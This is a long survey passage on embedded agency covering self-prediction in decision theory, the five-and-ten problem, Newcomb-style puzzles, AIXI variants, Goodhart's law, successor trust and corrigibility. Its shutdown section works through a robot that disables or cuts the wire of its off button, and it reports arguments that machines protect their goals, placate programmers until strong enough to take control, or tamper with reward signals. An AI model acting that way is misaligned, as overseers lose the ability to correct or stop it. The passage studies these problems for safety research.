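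In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, such an agent predicts that the copy will make the same choice, so it cooperates. Under classical game theory, the agent should defect, and decision theorists disagree about which choice is right. Meulemans and colleagues define two new kinds of equilibrium for agents who reason this way. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given its own beliefs, including those about how its actions correlate with other agents' actions. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is best given the actual similarities between the agents.

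A subjective embedded equilibrium is not always an embedded equilibrium. Suppose two agents have nothing in common, but each believes that the other will mirror its choice, and both cooperate. Each sees the other cooperate in every round, as it predicted, so neither has a reason to change its mind. This is a subjective embedded equilibrium but not an embedded one, because either agent could in fact defect while the other went on cooperating. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria if they have a grain of truth. The theorem doesn't guarantee that beliefs about untried actions will be correct. Kalai and Lehrer had earlier drawn a similar distinction in their work on subjective equilibria.

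Meulemans and colleagues again use reflective oracles to secure the grain of truth. Their reflective universal inductor is a Solomonoff-style predictor whose hypotheses include both all computable universes and universes that contain predictors like itself. Two agents that use it can predict each other consistently, no matter how many levels of "I think that you think" this involves.

Most of the team worked at Google, and Hutter was one of them. They take the idea that an agent should model itself as part of its environment from Demski and Garrabrant, of the safety community. Their mathematics comes from AIXI, Self-AIXI and the work on reflective oracles, tools that the two groups had built partly together.

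### What remains unbounded

None of these agents could run on a real computer. Each starts with a prior over infinitely many programs, and no program can answer all of a reflective oracle's questions. The limit-computable oracle is only a small step towards a practical one, because there is no way to tell from the search when an answer has settled. The number of candidates also grows very fast. At level 10, which covers only the first ten questions, each answer has 1,025 possible values, so there are about $10^{30}$ partial oracles. Self-AIXI removes the planning tree, but its model of itself is an average over every policy in an infinite set.

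Meulemans and colleagues present their universal agents as idealised, and see today's large AI models as practical counterparts that can predict both what they will observe and what they will do. These models don't automatically have a grain of truth, so the convergence theorems don't apply to them as they stand.

An agent with a reflective oracle can also consider worlds that compute the agent itself, but only because its hypotheses may use the oracle too. Soares's time-limited predictor had to exclude every world that computes it. Wyeth and colleagues note that their convergence results hold even if the environment doesn't use the oracle. The agent still has to use it, so a universe without an oracle can contain only an approximation of the agent, and nobody has proved the same theorems for that approximation.

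## Choosing when one's own action is part of the world model

An agent that can predict others of its own kind can often predict itself, which makes choosing harder. Suppose an agent is certain that it will take action A. To evaluate the alternative, B, it asks how likely a reward r would be if it took B, and the usual formula for conditional probability gives

$$P(r \mid B) = \frac{P(r \wedge B)}{P(B)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

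The formula leaves the value of B undefined rather than low. Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is hard to avoid for a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code. Such an agent is certain of every logical truth, including what its code will output. The standard model avoids the problem because its agent has no beliefs about its own policy.

### Can a deliberating agent predict itself?

Decades earlier, philosophers had asked whether people can assign probabilities to their own options while still deciding among them. Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argued that no adequate model of decision should contain such probabilities. He considered them unnecessary because a decision-maker needs to know only what each act would lead to and how good that would be. He also argued that probabilities are supposed to show up in betting, but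 bets on one's own acts don't reveal them. For example, a person offered enough money to wear shorts outdoors will accept the bet and wear the shorts, whatever the odds.

Spohn added that the ban has to cover more than acts. If an event E depends on whether I do H, my probability for E fixes my probability for H:

$$P(H) = \frac{P(E) - P(E \mid \neg H)}{P(E \mid H) - P(E \mid \neg H)}.$$

For example, suppose a traveller gives herself a 0.9 chance of catching her train if she takes a taxi and a 0.4 chance if she walks. If she also puts her overall chance at 0.65, she has in effect assigned probability 0.5 to taking the taxi. Spohn therefore preferred a model by Peter Fishburn that starts with a separate probability distribution over consequences for each act. This model doesn't require dividing by the probability of the act, so it avoids the division by zero.

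The philosopher Isaac Levi reached a similar conclusion by a different argument about betting, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose I prefer tea to coffee, and someone offers me a ticket that pays ten dollars if I choose tea. I can buy the ticket and then choose tea, so I should be willing to pay anything up to ten dollars. If my betting price measures my degree of belief, I am certain that I will choose tea. Coffee is then no longer a serious possibility, so I have only one option left. The same reasoning removes every inferior option from every decision, so a theory of rational choice would have nothing left to rule out. Levi says that probabilities for one's own options are useless in deliberation and that nobody should use them to calculate expected values, but he doesn't say they are incoherent.

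Wlodek Rabinowicz criticised these arguments in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002), objecting that someone who doubts whether they will choose tea after buying the ticket may well refuse to pay nearly ten dollars for it. Levi replied that "buy the ticket and choose tea" is one of the options, and that a person who doubts they can carry out an option doesn't have it. This reply assumes complete control, which an agent made of ordinary hardware lacks. The tea example also seems to show only that bets are a poor measure of belief about things one controls, not that there is no belief to measure.

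According to *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), James Joyce and Alan Hájek hold that an agent can assign probabilities to the options it is still deciding between. Joyce argued for this in a 2002 article on Levi. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek answers the arguments from agency and betting, among others, and suggests several uses for these probabilities. He also warns that if rational people could lack probabilities for some propositions, this would threaten the ratio formula for conditional probability and much else in Bayesian theory. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), a reply published alongside his article, accepts some of his criticisms but maintains that he overlooked the most plausible version of the view he opposes. In *Heart of DARCness* (2016), Price suggests that the two sides often talk past each other.

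A person who writes down a decision problem can follow Spohn and leave the acts without probabilities. But an embedded agent that builds its own model by learning to predict everything in its world will form probabilities for its own acts, whether or not they help it choose. Its evidence about what it will do can come from reading its own code or observing its past behavior.

### The irrational man

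Self-knowledge can cause problems even without probabilities. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, compares the problem to the Liar, the sentence that declares itself false. In his example, Mr. Z offers Adam two boxes with ten dollars in each. Adam may take the left box or both boxes. Mr. Z, whom Adam trusts completely, promises him another hundred dollars if he acts irrationally.

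Taking only one box looks irrational, so Adam considers doing that to get the bonus. But if it would earn him the bonus, it is rational, and so it doesn't earn the bonus. Taking both boxes as the "irrational" choice fails for the same reason. Tossing a coin doesn't help, because Adam can work out that a rational toss wouldn't earn the bonus either, which makes taking both boxes better than tossing.

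Gaifman concludes that Adam must leave the promise out of his deliberation and take the twenty dollars. If Adam takes one box on a whim, Mr. Z can still see that he acted irrationally and pay him as promised, but Adam can't use this possibility as a reason for his choice.

In a companion puzzle, the bonus is for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and correctly expects the hundred dollars, but he shouldn't go to extra trouble because of it. If he pays someone eleven dollars to open a stuck second box that contains ten, he has acted irrationally and loses the bonus. Gaifman proposes an "acyclicity" principle that keeps such loops out of an agent's reasoning, and derives Spohn's and Levi's rules about self-prediction from it. The principle is sensible advice for someone who can see the loop, but in the five-and-ten problem the loop is hidden inside a valid mathematical proof.

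### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can have either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the case with two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. The universe, U, outputs 10 if the agent outputs 10, and 5 if the agent outputs 5. The agent, A, spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form

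$$[A() = 5 \rightarrow U() = x] \;\wedge\; [A() = 10 \rightarrow U() = y],$$

where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof of one with x greater than y, it outputs 5. Otherwise it outputs 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five. This happens even though the obvious sentence to prove has x = 5 and y = 10, which gives the agent no reason to take the five.

This happens partly because a sentence with the arrow, the logician's "if … then", counts as true whenever its first half is false. "If the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is therefore true of any agent that takes the five.

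The other ingredient is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable" in some formal system that includes enough arithmetic. One might expect the system to prove □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true", for every sentence P. Löb showed that it can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway. In symbols,

$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

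Surprisingly, it follows that "This sentence is provable" is provable, because the system can prove that the sentence is true if it is provable. By contrast, the truth of "This sentence is true" depends only on itself, so nothing determines whether it is true.

The agent's reasoning has the same structure. Let P be the sentence with x = 5 and y = 0, which means that taking the five yields five dollars and taking the ten yields nothing.

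- Suppose that P is provable. With enough time, the agent finds a proof. Since 5 is greater than 0, it outputs 5.
- The universe then outputs 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent doesn't output 10, so the second half is true as well. Hence P is true.
- These two steps use only the code of A and U, so the agent's own proof system can carry them out. The system therefore proves □P → P.
- By Löb's theorem, the system proves P. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

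Nothing in this argument is false. The agent can also prove that taking the ten would get it ten dollars. Together, the two results imply only that the agent won't take the ten, which is true. Giving the agent more time to think doesn't help, because a longer search makes it more certain to find the proof.

The program is somewhat rigged, because it takes the ten by default and looks only for reasons to take the five. Demski and Garrabrant consider a fairer agent that looks for any proof about the values of both actions, trying short proofs first, and takes the better action. It gets the ten in this simple universe because the legitimate proof is very short. But if a complicated universe paid the same amounts by a route that is hard to analyse, the legitimate proof would be long, while the spurious one would hardly grow because it doesn't involve analysing that route. The fairer agent may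 then take the five too.

People don't seem to have this problem. Someone who knows they will take the ten may think, "I'd have to be blind to take the five." This odd prediction is harmless because they still take the ten. The formal agent makes its odd prediction about the better option, so it never tries that option.

### Why uncertainty and exploration are not enough

No real agent is certain of its own actions, since its hardware could fail, for instance. This uncertainty removes the division by zero, but Demski and Garrabrant argue that it doesn't make the resulting estimates sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged agent would do many other foolish things, even though the right path itself may be excellent. Uncertainty doesn't help proof-based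 agents either. One that is 95 per cent sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still run through the spurious proof within that 95 per cent.

A stronger remedy, called epsilon-exploration, is to make the agent try every action at random with some small probability ε. An agent that faces similar choices often enough will then sometimes take the ten and see that it pays ten dollars. The agent must not know in advance when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. One way to ensure this is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do.

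But an agent that explores learns what happens when it does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as its normal policy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard to an interviewer who can read its code. An honest shift is worth $100 to the agent, and a shift with a theft is worth $150. The interviewer may overlook a one-in-a-hundred chance of a random theft and hire the agent. After a few hundred shifts, the agent learns from its records that stealing pays $50 more. If it then adopts stealing as its normal policy, no interviewer who can read its code will hire it, and it earns nothing.

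### Predictors and copies

The interviewer matters because part of the world contains a good model of the agent. Demski and Garrabrant call such cases "Newcomblike", after a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box contains $1,000 and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

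Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by how good it would be to learn that one was going to take it. Causal decision theory considers only what the action would bring about. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, and the agent starts out thinking that the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty:

| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 | 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000 |
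| Causal | 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000 | 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000 |

The evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, report a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4 per cent favoured taking both boxes and 21.3 per cent favoured taking one. They also note that when the stakes are large, the predictor needs to be only slightly better than chance for the evidential agent to take one box. With these amounts, it must be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. Employers create a similar problem when they judge whether applicants are trustworthy.

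Levi rejects Newcomb's problem altogether. By Spohn's formula, an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to the box being full also assigns a probability of 0.5 to its own choice of one box. If an agent can't assign probabilities to its own choices while deliberating, Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem. This argument removes the puzzle as philosophers state it, but a program whose code someone else can read will still face predictors and have to act.

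In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent faces an exact copy of itself instead of a predictor, and an evidential agent cooperates. Demski and Garrabrant suggest treating an exact copy as fully under the agent's "logical control", and agents that are merely similar as less so. They don't know how to calculate how quickly control should decrease as similarity decreases.

A predictor can also announce its prediction. An agent that always does the opposite makes any announced prediction wrong, as with the computer whose announcement lit the wrong bulb. If an agent sometimes acts as predicted, the predictor can manipulate it by choosing which correct prediction to announce. The agent can defend itself by deciding in advance how it will respond to each announcement.

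Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the value of deciding in advance with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob's payoffs make it best for him to be honest. If Alice has a low card, showing it costs her nothing. But if Bob knows that she always shows low cards, he can tell that a hidden card is high, and she then loses a dollar, so her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob always says 1/2 and she always loses 25 cents. She therefore does better on average by hiding her card even when it is low, as updateless decision theory recommends.

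### Decisions that unfold over time

Philosophers had mostly compared causal and evidential theories on single choices. Everitt and colleagues extended them to an agent that acts repeatedly and is part of its environment. In their model, the environment has a hidden state s, such as the content of the opaque box, that may influence both the agent's actions and its percepts. After history h, the agent predicts the result of action a by averaging over the hidden states:

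$$\text{evidential: } \sum_s \mu(s \mid h, a)\,\mu(e \mid s, h, a), \qquad \text{causal: } \sum_s \mu(s \mid h)\,\mu(e \mid s, h, a).$$

The only difference is whether the action a counts as evidence about s. The agent's model has to give every action a positive probability, because the agent couldn't otherwise consider that action. The agent's actual policy is deterministic, so these probabilities make the model wrong about the agent by design.

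When an agent acts over several steps, evidential decision theory has two versions. An action-evidential agent treats only its next action as evidence. A policy-evidential agent also treats everything it plans to do later as evidence, including its responses to events that may never happen. Everitt and colleagues prove that causal decision theory has only one version, because a causal agent never treats its own current or future choices as evidence.

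"Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory" illustrates the difference with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and doesn't cause the infection, but infected people are more likely to do it. In a longer version, the agent can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The paper also extends Newcomb's problem in two ways. In one variant, the agent may first pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. In the other, it may look inside the opaque box before choosing.

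| Problem | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Doesn't sign, takes one box | Signs, takes one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Doesn't mind, takes both |
| Kitten | Doesn't pet | Doesn't pet | Pets |
| Kitten and doctor | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet | Sees the doctor, pets |

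The policy-evidential agent skips the doctor because its plan not to pet any kitten already makes it think it is healthy. The causal agent signs the contract only if the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction. It pays $300,000 to bind itself to a choice that the evidential agents make without paying. The evidential agents refuse to look in the box because they know they would take both boxes after seeing the contents.

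Everitt and colleagues compare the theories by how much utility their agents end up with. The causal agent does badly in the Newcomb problems and the evidential agents do badly in the kitten problem, so Everitt and colleagues conclude that neither theory is the final answer.

Another weakness of the causal theory is that an agent's actions can depend on how the modeler divides uncertainty between the hidden state and later chance. Two models can differ in this division yet give identical probabilities to every sequence of actions and percepts. An evidential agent acts the same under both models, but a causal agent may act differently. Similarly, for McCarthy and Hayes, what a machine "can" do depended on where one chose to cut it.

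Everitt and colleagues also admit that neither kind of agent models its environment as containing itself. If an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent running the same source code, the opponent defects exactly when the agent does. This link is logical rather than causal, and the paper's causal graphs cannot represent it.

### Joint AIXI

These theories take the environment model as given. In joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter let the agent learn one. Ordinary AIXI treats its actions as inputs and predicts only percepts. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's universal prior, $\xi_U$, to the whole sequence of alternating actions and percepts, as if a single program had produced both. It predicts the next percept with

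$$\xi_U(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \ldots a_{t-1} e_{t-1}\, a_t)$$

and plans the actions that maximise expected reward under these predictions. A hypothesis gains weight whenever it predicted the agent's action well, so the agent's own behaviour is evidence about its world. This makes joint AIXI an action-evidential agent.

No program in the prior can compute joint AIXI's actions, so the true history comes from outside the hypothesis class and the usual convergence guarantee doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They then consider one of the simplest possible environments, where every action is 0 or 1 and the percept is just a reward equal to the action.

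In this environment, they prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never comes to predict the copied bit with confidence. The total probability it gives to the correct percepts, given the actions, tends to zero. The sequence can't be computable, but a person would see at once that the environment copies the action. Ordinary AIXI learns this too. "Copy the action" is one of its hypotheses, and that hypothesis never loses weight for failing to predict the actions because it only has to predict the percepts.

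Normalising the prior repairs the failure. Solomonoff's prior leaves some probability for the sequence ending, and normalisation shares this out among the possible next symbols:

$$\hat\xi_U(x \mid h) = \frac{\xi_U(x \mid h)}{\sum_{x'} \xi_U(x' \mid h)}.$$

With this change, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every computable deterministic environment, even if an adversary picks the actions. The proof relies on a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane about predicting selected bits of a sequence.

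Together, the two results show that the original agent's persistent error in the copying environment is to keep expecting no bit at all. Normalised predictions always converge here, so the probability of the wrong bit must become negligible compared with that of the right one. Suppose the agent gives probability 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one and 0.399 to the sequence ending. Normalising raises the probability of the correct bit to 0.998. If the probability of the sequence ending is interpreted as the probability of death, as Martin and colleagues proposed, the agent has learned the copying rule but keeps assigning too much probability to its own imminent death.

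It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever fail this way by itself, because the proof requires an adversary and joint AIXI's own policy may never produce the harmful sequence. No one has proved that it learns to behave well in ordinary environments, either. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments with real randomness, though they leave the question open. They also mention a variant that considers the same hypotheses but updates their weights only on how well they predict percepts. Its predictions are at most a constant factor worse than ordinary AIXI's, so the copying environment is not a problem for it.

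### An evidential agent with a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles, which let AIXI-like agents predict one another, remove the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes an agent that predicts actions and percepts together, as joint AIXI does, but with hypotheses that can use the oracle. The true history is then in the hypothesis class, so ordinary convergence theorems apply. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, given its history and that action.

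Wyeth points out that this agent never divides by zero, because its prior gives a positive probability to every finite history. Meulemans and colleagues impose the same condition on their self-predicting agents and call it a "grain of uncertainty". One way to satisfy the condition is to include a universe of pure noise among the hypotheses.

This guarantees an answer, but the answer can be bad, as a Bayesian version of the five-and-ten problem shows. Suppose an agent gives weight 0.999 to an ordinary universe where each bill is worth its face value and the agent takes the five, slipping and taking the ten once in a million times. It gives the remaining 0.001 to a universe of noise, where it takes either bill with equal probability and receives $3 on average. If it took the ten, noise would be about 500 times as likely an explanation as a slip. The agent therefore expects about $3.01 from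 the ten and about $5 from the five, and takes the five. A causal agent with the same beliefs wouldn't treat its choice as evidence about which universe it is in, so it would expect about $9.99 from the ten and take it.

Wyeth leaves open what happens when learning drives the probabilities of some actions very close to zero. One of his results assumes that something outside the agent's control sometimes picks each action at random. He concedes that this amounts to assuming exploration.

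Like Self-AIXI, the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on its self-model to predict its later actions, because it may not control them. Wyeth gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep entering these rooms, planning each time to behave properly once inside. An agent that predicts its own behaviour can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

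The drawback is that the agent may distrust itself needlessly, like the Self-AIXI that never opened the door to the two levers. In a similar example, "sink or swim", a good swimmer may never set out for another island because it thinks it might choose to sink.

Wyeth tried to prove that an agent will act almost optimally if it is confident enough that it will act sensibly in the future. He later added a note that the theorem is broken, because the agent may undervalue actions it doesn't normally take, and that he doesn't think it is true as stated. This is the five-and-ten problem again, in an agent with unlimited computing power and an oracle.

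### What the proofs added

Much of the general puzzle predates the AI safety community. Newcomb's problem dates from the 1960s, Spohn objected in 1977 to agents assigning probabilities to their own acts, and Gaifman analysed self-reference in choice in 1999. The division by zero occurs whenever an agent uses the ratio formula for conditional probability to condition on an act to which it has assigned probability zero. Spohn's principle would forbid that assignment.

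The five-and-ten agent reasons validly from true premises about two short programs and, because of Löb's theorem, reliably takes the worse option. This differs from the earlier results. Spohn and Levi argued that self-prediction is useless to a deliberator, and Gaifman showed that some information about one's own choice can't serve as a reason, but the five-and-ten agent doesn't misuse information in these ways. Avoiding its failure seems to require an account of what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true, and Demski and Garrabrant note that most existing theories of counterfactuals don't cover such cases.

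"Embedded Agency" cites a 2013 text by Benja Fallenstein and a 2017 one by Garrabrant for this problem. Gary Drescher had already discussed how a deterministic machine can weigh actions that it isn't going to take in his book *Good and Real* (2006), so the dates of those citations don't establish who thought of the problem first.

The Hutter school's work came later and drew on both traditions. Everitt and colleagues began their paper at a MIRI-sponsored workshop in Canberra. They took their two decision theories from philosophy and their model of an agent computed by the environment from Orseau and Ring. Their extension of these theories to sequences of choices was new. Wyeth and Hutter also proved new theorems about an agent that others had only assumed would fail.

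## Trusting a successor and keeping internal parts aligned

The swimmer who stays ashore for fear that they will choose to sink does not trust their later self. Demski and Garrabrant see the same problem whenever an agent delegates work to a helper, a redesigned version of itself or its future self. They describe this as a special kind of principal-agent problem, a term from economics.

### Hired managers and later selves

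In a principal-agent problem, a principal relies on an agent who knows or does things that the principal can't see. Adam Smith complained in 1776 that company directors watch over other people's money less carefully than their own. Stephen Ross gave the problem its modern form in 1973, and in 1979 Bengt Holmström worked out how the best contract depends on what the principal can observe.

For example, suppose a project pays its owner 100 if it succeeds. It succeeds with probability 0.8 if the manager works hard and 0.4 if not, and the manager finds working hard as bad as losing 10. The owner sees only the result. A bonus b for success makes hard work worthwhile if 0.8b − 10 is at least 0.4b, so b must be at least 25. With a bonus of 25, the owner expects 80 − 20 = 60, compared with 40 from a manager who gets no bonus and doesn't try.

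The owner could calculate this bonus because they knew the manager's options and the cost of each, and could recognise success. A delegate much more intelligent than its principal may have options the principal has never thought of, including ways to fake success. But a designer, unlike an employer, can choose what the delegate wants. This would remove the conflict of interest if the designer could specify exactly what the delegate should want. Demski and Garrabrant worry more that nobody knows how to define a successor that isn't malicious than that a successor might be malicious.

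In 1955, the economist Robert Strotz treated a person's later self as a delegate. He showed that under most ways of discounting the future, people will make plans that they later abandon, even if they learn nothing new. Suppose someone divides the value of a reward by 1 + d, where d is the delay in days, and must choose between $40 on a given day and $70 the day after.

- A week ahead, the $40 is worth 40/8 = 5 and the $70 is worth 70/9, or about 7.8. The person plans to wait for the $70.
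- On the day, the $40 is worth 40 and the $70 is worth 70/2 = 35. The person takes the $40.

According to Strotz, people can cope by binding themselves in advance or by choosing the best plan that their later selves will actually follow. Self-AIXI does something like the latter, since it predicts its own later behaviour instead of assuming that this behaviour will be optimal.

In Strotz's model, the later self differs only in its preferences. Demski and Garrabrant add a source of conflict that would remain even if the preferences never changed. The standard defence of Bayesian updating is that if an agent learns in any other way, its actions on Monday will conflict with its actions on Tuesday. An embedded agent is too small to do Bayesian updating, so it can't avoid the conflict this way.

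### Goodhart's law and the optimizer's curse

A principal who can't state a goal exactly has to use a stand-in for it. Governments, for example, had tried to steer the economy using statistical relations involving the money supply. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank of England, observed that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point in 1976 about social indicators such as test scores.

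In 2018 David Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished several mechanisms behind the law. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the mildest with a coach who picks basketball players by height. Height correlates imperfectly with ability, so the tallest candidates will on average be less good than their height suggests. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It arises even if every estimate is right on average. Suppose three projects are each worth 100, and each estimate is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The highest estimate is 110 unless all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. Someone who picks the project with the highest estimate will therefore expect 107.5 on average and get 100. Three petroleum engineers described a similar effect in 1971 to explain why oil companies that won auctions for drilling rights often lost money.

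The remedy is to correct each estimate for its likely error before choosing, which sometimes changes the choice. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the true values y follow a normal distribution, here with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement x is y plus or minus 10. Suppose one candidate measures 10.5 and another −8. A chooser who compares only the measurements takes the first. But the first candidate's true value is either 0.5 or 20.5, and the second's is either 2 or −18. Values as extreme as 20.5 and −18 practically never occur, so the true values must be 0.5 and 2, and the second candidate is better. This correction works only if the chooser's beliefs about y and the errors are roughly right, and an embedded agent can't assume they are.

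The other mechanisms are harder to correct. A stand-in may track the goal over the ordinary range but fail outside it. Height may predict athletic ability among most people, for example, but the tallest man on record needed leg braces to walk. Acting on the stand-in may also have no effect on the goal, just as carrying an umbrella does not make it rain. Finally, candidates who know they are being selected for height may wear thick-soled shoes to seem taller.

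In 2015, Jessica Taylor proposed a partial defence called quantilization. The agent starts with a distribution of actions whose average error is known to be at most c, such as the actions people ordinarily take. It then picks at random from the fraction f of them that it rates highest. Even if all the error lies in that fraction, the expected overestimate is at most c/f. With c = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 if the agent chooses from the top tenth and 1 if it chooses from the top hundredth. Demski and Garrabrant like the bound but ask where a trusted distribution would come from. They also note that such an agent has no particular reason to build successors that limit themselves in the same way.

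### A delegate more intelligent than its principal

In 1965 I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". MIRI's researchers later turned part of this condition into the technical question of how an agent can trust a successor to use its intelligence for the agent's goals without being able to predict what the successor will do. They named this problem Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who had found it hard to write about characters more intelligent than himself.

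People trust their later selves in everyday life. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone who plans a driving route through a new city but leaves the individual steps to their later self. Standard decision theory can't describe this kind of trust because its agents are logically omniscient. An agent that knows its successor will act rationally can also work out exactly what the successor will do.

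An agent also can't simply trust any successor that reasons as it does. Suppose an agent acts only after proving, in some formal system, that an action is safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule in the same system. It doesn't know what the successor will do, so it has to prove in general that whatever the system proves safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this for every action can also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. The agent may be able to approve a successor with a weaker system, but the successor after that would need a weaker one still. If the agent gives up on proof and trusts its successors without a reason, it risks the endless postponement that Fallenstein and Soares found. Demski and Garrabrant report that the known ways to avoid both failures work only for limited agents, such as ones that aim for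 a good-enough result.

The successor also faces difficulties, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to those of an adult trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may want things that make no sense, and the adult can get almost any answer by choosing the right question. A machine that learns what people want can steer their answers in the same way. Giving people a drug that made them want nothing but the drug would make their wishes very easy to satisfy.

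In 2011 Daniel Dewey showed how to avoid one version of this problem. An agent whose goal is for a box to report high rewards will tamper with the box. If the agent instead uses the current box to rate the expected results of each plan, plans for tampering get a low rating. This is close to the "realistic" value function that kept the chess player from rewriting its goal. The method preserves the box's current standard for rating results, even if that standard is a bad one.

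### Correction and shutdown

Designers want to be able to correct a machine after building it, since nobody expects to specify a goal perfectly at the first attempt. Alan Turing described the simplest method in a 1951 radio talk, where he imagined keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". In another talk that year, he said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if we can't interfere with a machine's operation once we have started it, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire.

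Wiener's reason was that the machine may act so fast that it finishes before anyone has the information to step in. Neither remark explains why a machine would resist correction. Omohundro gave a reason in 2008, arguing that agents will protect themselves and their goals. Soares and Fallenstein add that punishing a machine for trying to take control would only teach it to placate its programmers until it was strong enough to succeed.

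In a 2015 paper, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong called a system "corrigible" if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it despite incentives to resist. They studied a machine with a shutdown button. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, and should neither prevent nor provoke a press. It should also make sure that anything it builds has the same properties. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

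A small example shows why this is hard. Suppose a robot gets 10 units of value if it finishes a job and 0 if someone switches it off first, and it thinks the two outcomes are equally likely. Leaving the off button alone has an expected value of 5. Disabling the button subtracts 1 unit but ensures the robot finishes, which gives it 9, so it disables the button.

The paper examined a remedy that Armstrong had proposed, which pays the robot compensation for a press. If $U_N$ is its normal utility and $U_S$ the utility of shutting down, its utility after a press becomes

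$$U_S + \theta, \qquad \theta = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}].$$

In the example, a press is now also worth 10. Leaving the button alone is worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. But the robot is now indifferent to whether the button works. It will cut the button's wire if this saves a hundredth of a unit, and it won't give up any value to repair the wire or to give its successors a button. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements.

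In 2016 the Hutter school also contributed, with a paper by Orseau and Armstrong on when a learning agent can be interrupted repeatedly without learning to avoid interruptions. They proved that some standard learning algorithms already have this property and that others need only a small change. Their result covers what an agent learns from interruptions, but not an agent that understands the button and plans around it.

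### Conflict within one agent

The last group of problems in Demski and Garrabrant's list concerns agents whose parts work against each other. Psychologists and biologists had described real examples long before.

George Ainslie, a psychiatrist, built on Strotz's problem from the 1970s onwards. He argued that a person consists of competing interests, each dominant at different times, which have to bargain with one another. A person might face the choice between $40 now and $70 tomorrow once a week for four weeks. If they see today's choice as a precedent for the rest, they are choosing between four smaller rewards, worth 49.5 under the same discounting, and four larger ones, worth 50.2, so they wait. Ainslie thought that personal rules, such as never drinking before dinner, work this way. A single lapse can break the bargain because it makes later good choices less credible.

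Genes within an organism can also conflict. A mouse normally passes a gene it carries in one copy to half its offspring. Some male mice carry a set of genes called the t haplotype, which disables sperm that lack it and so reaches 90 per cent or more of their offspring. It spreads even though two copies usually kill a mouse or make a male sterile. In 1971 the biologist Egbert Leigh compared the genome to a parliament, in which genes have a common interest in suppressing any that harm the rest.

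Demski and Garrabrant describe similar conflicts between the parts of a designed agent. If one part forms beliefs and another uses them to judge its own success, it may be easier for the second to fool the first than to succeed. Designers could in principle give these parts better goals, but they don't always design the parts themselves. They often search a large space of programs for one that performs well, without knowing how it works.

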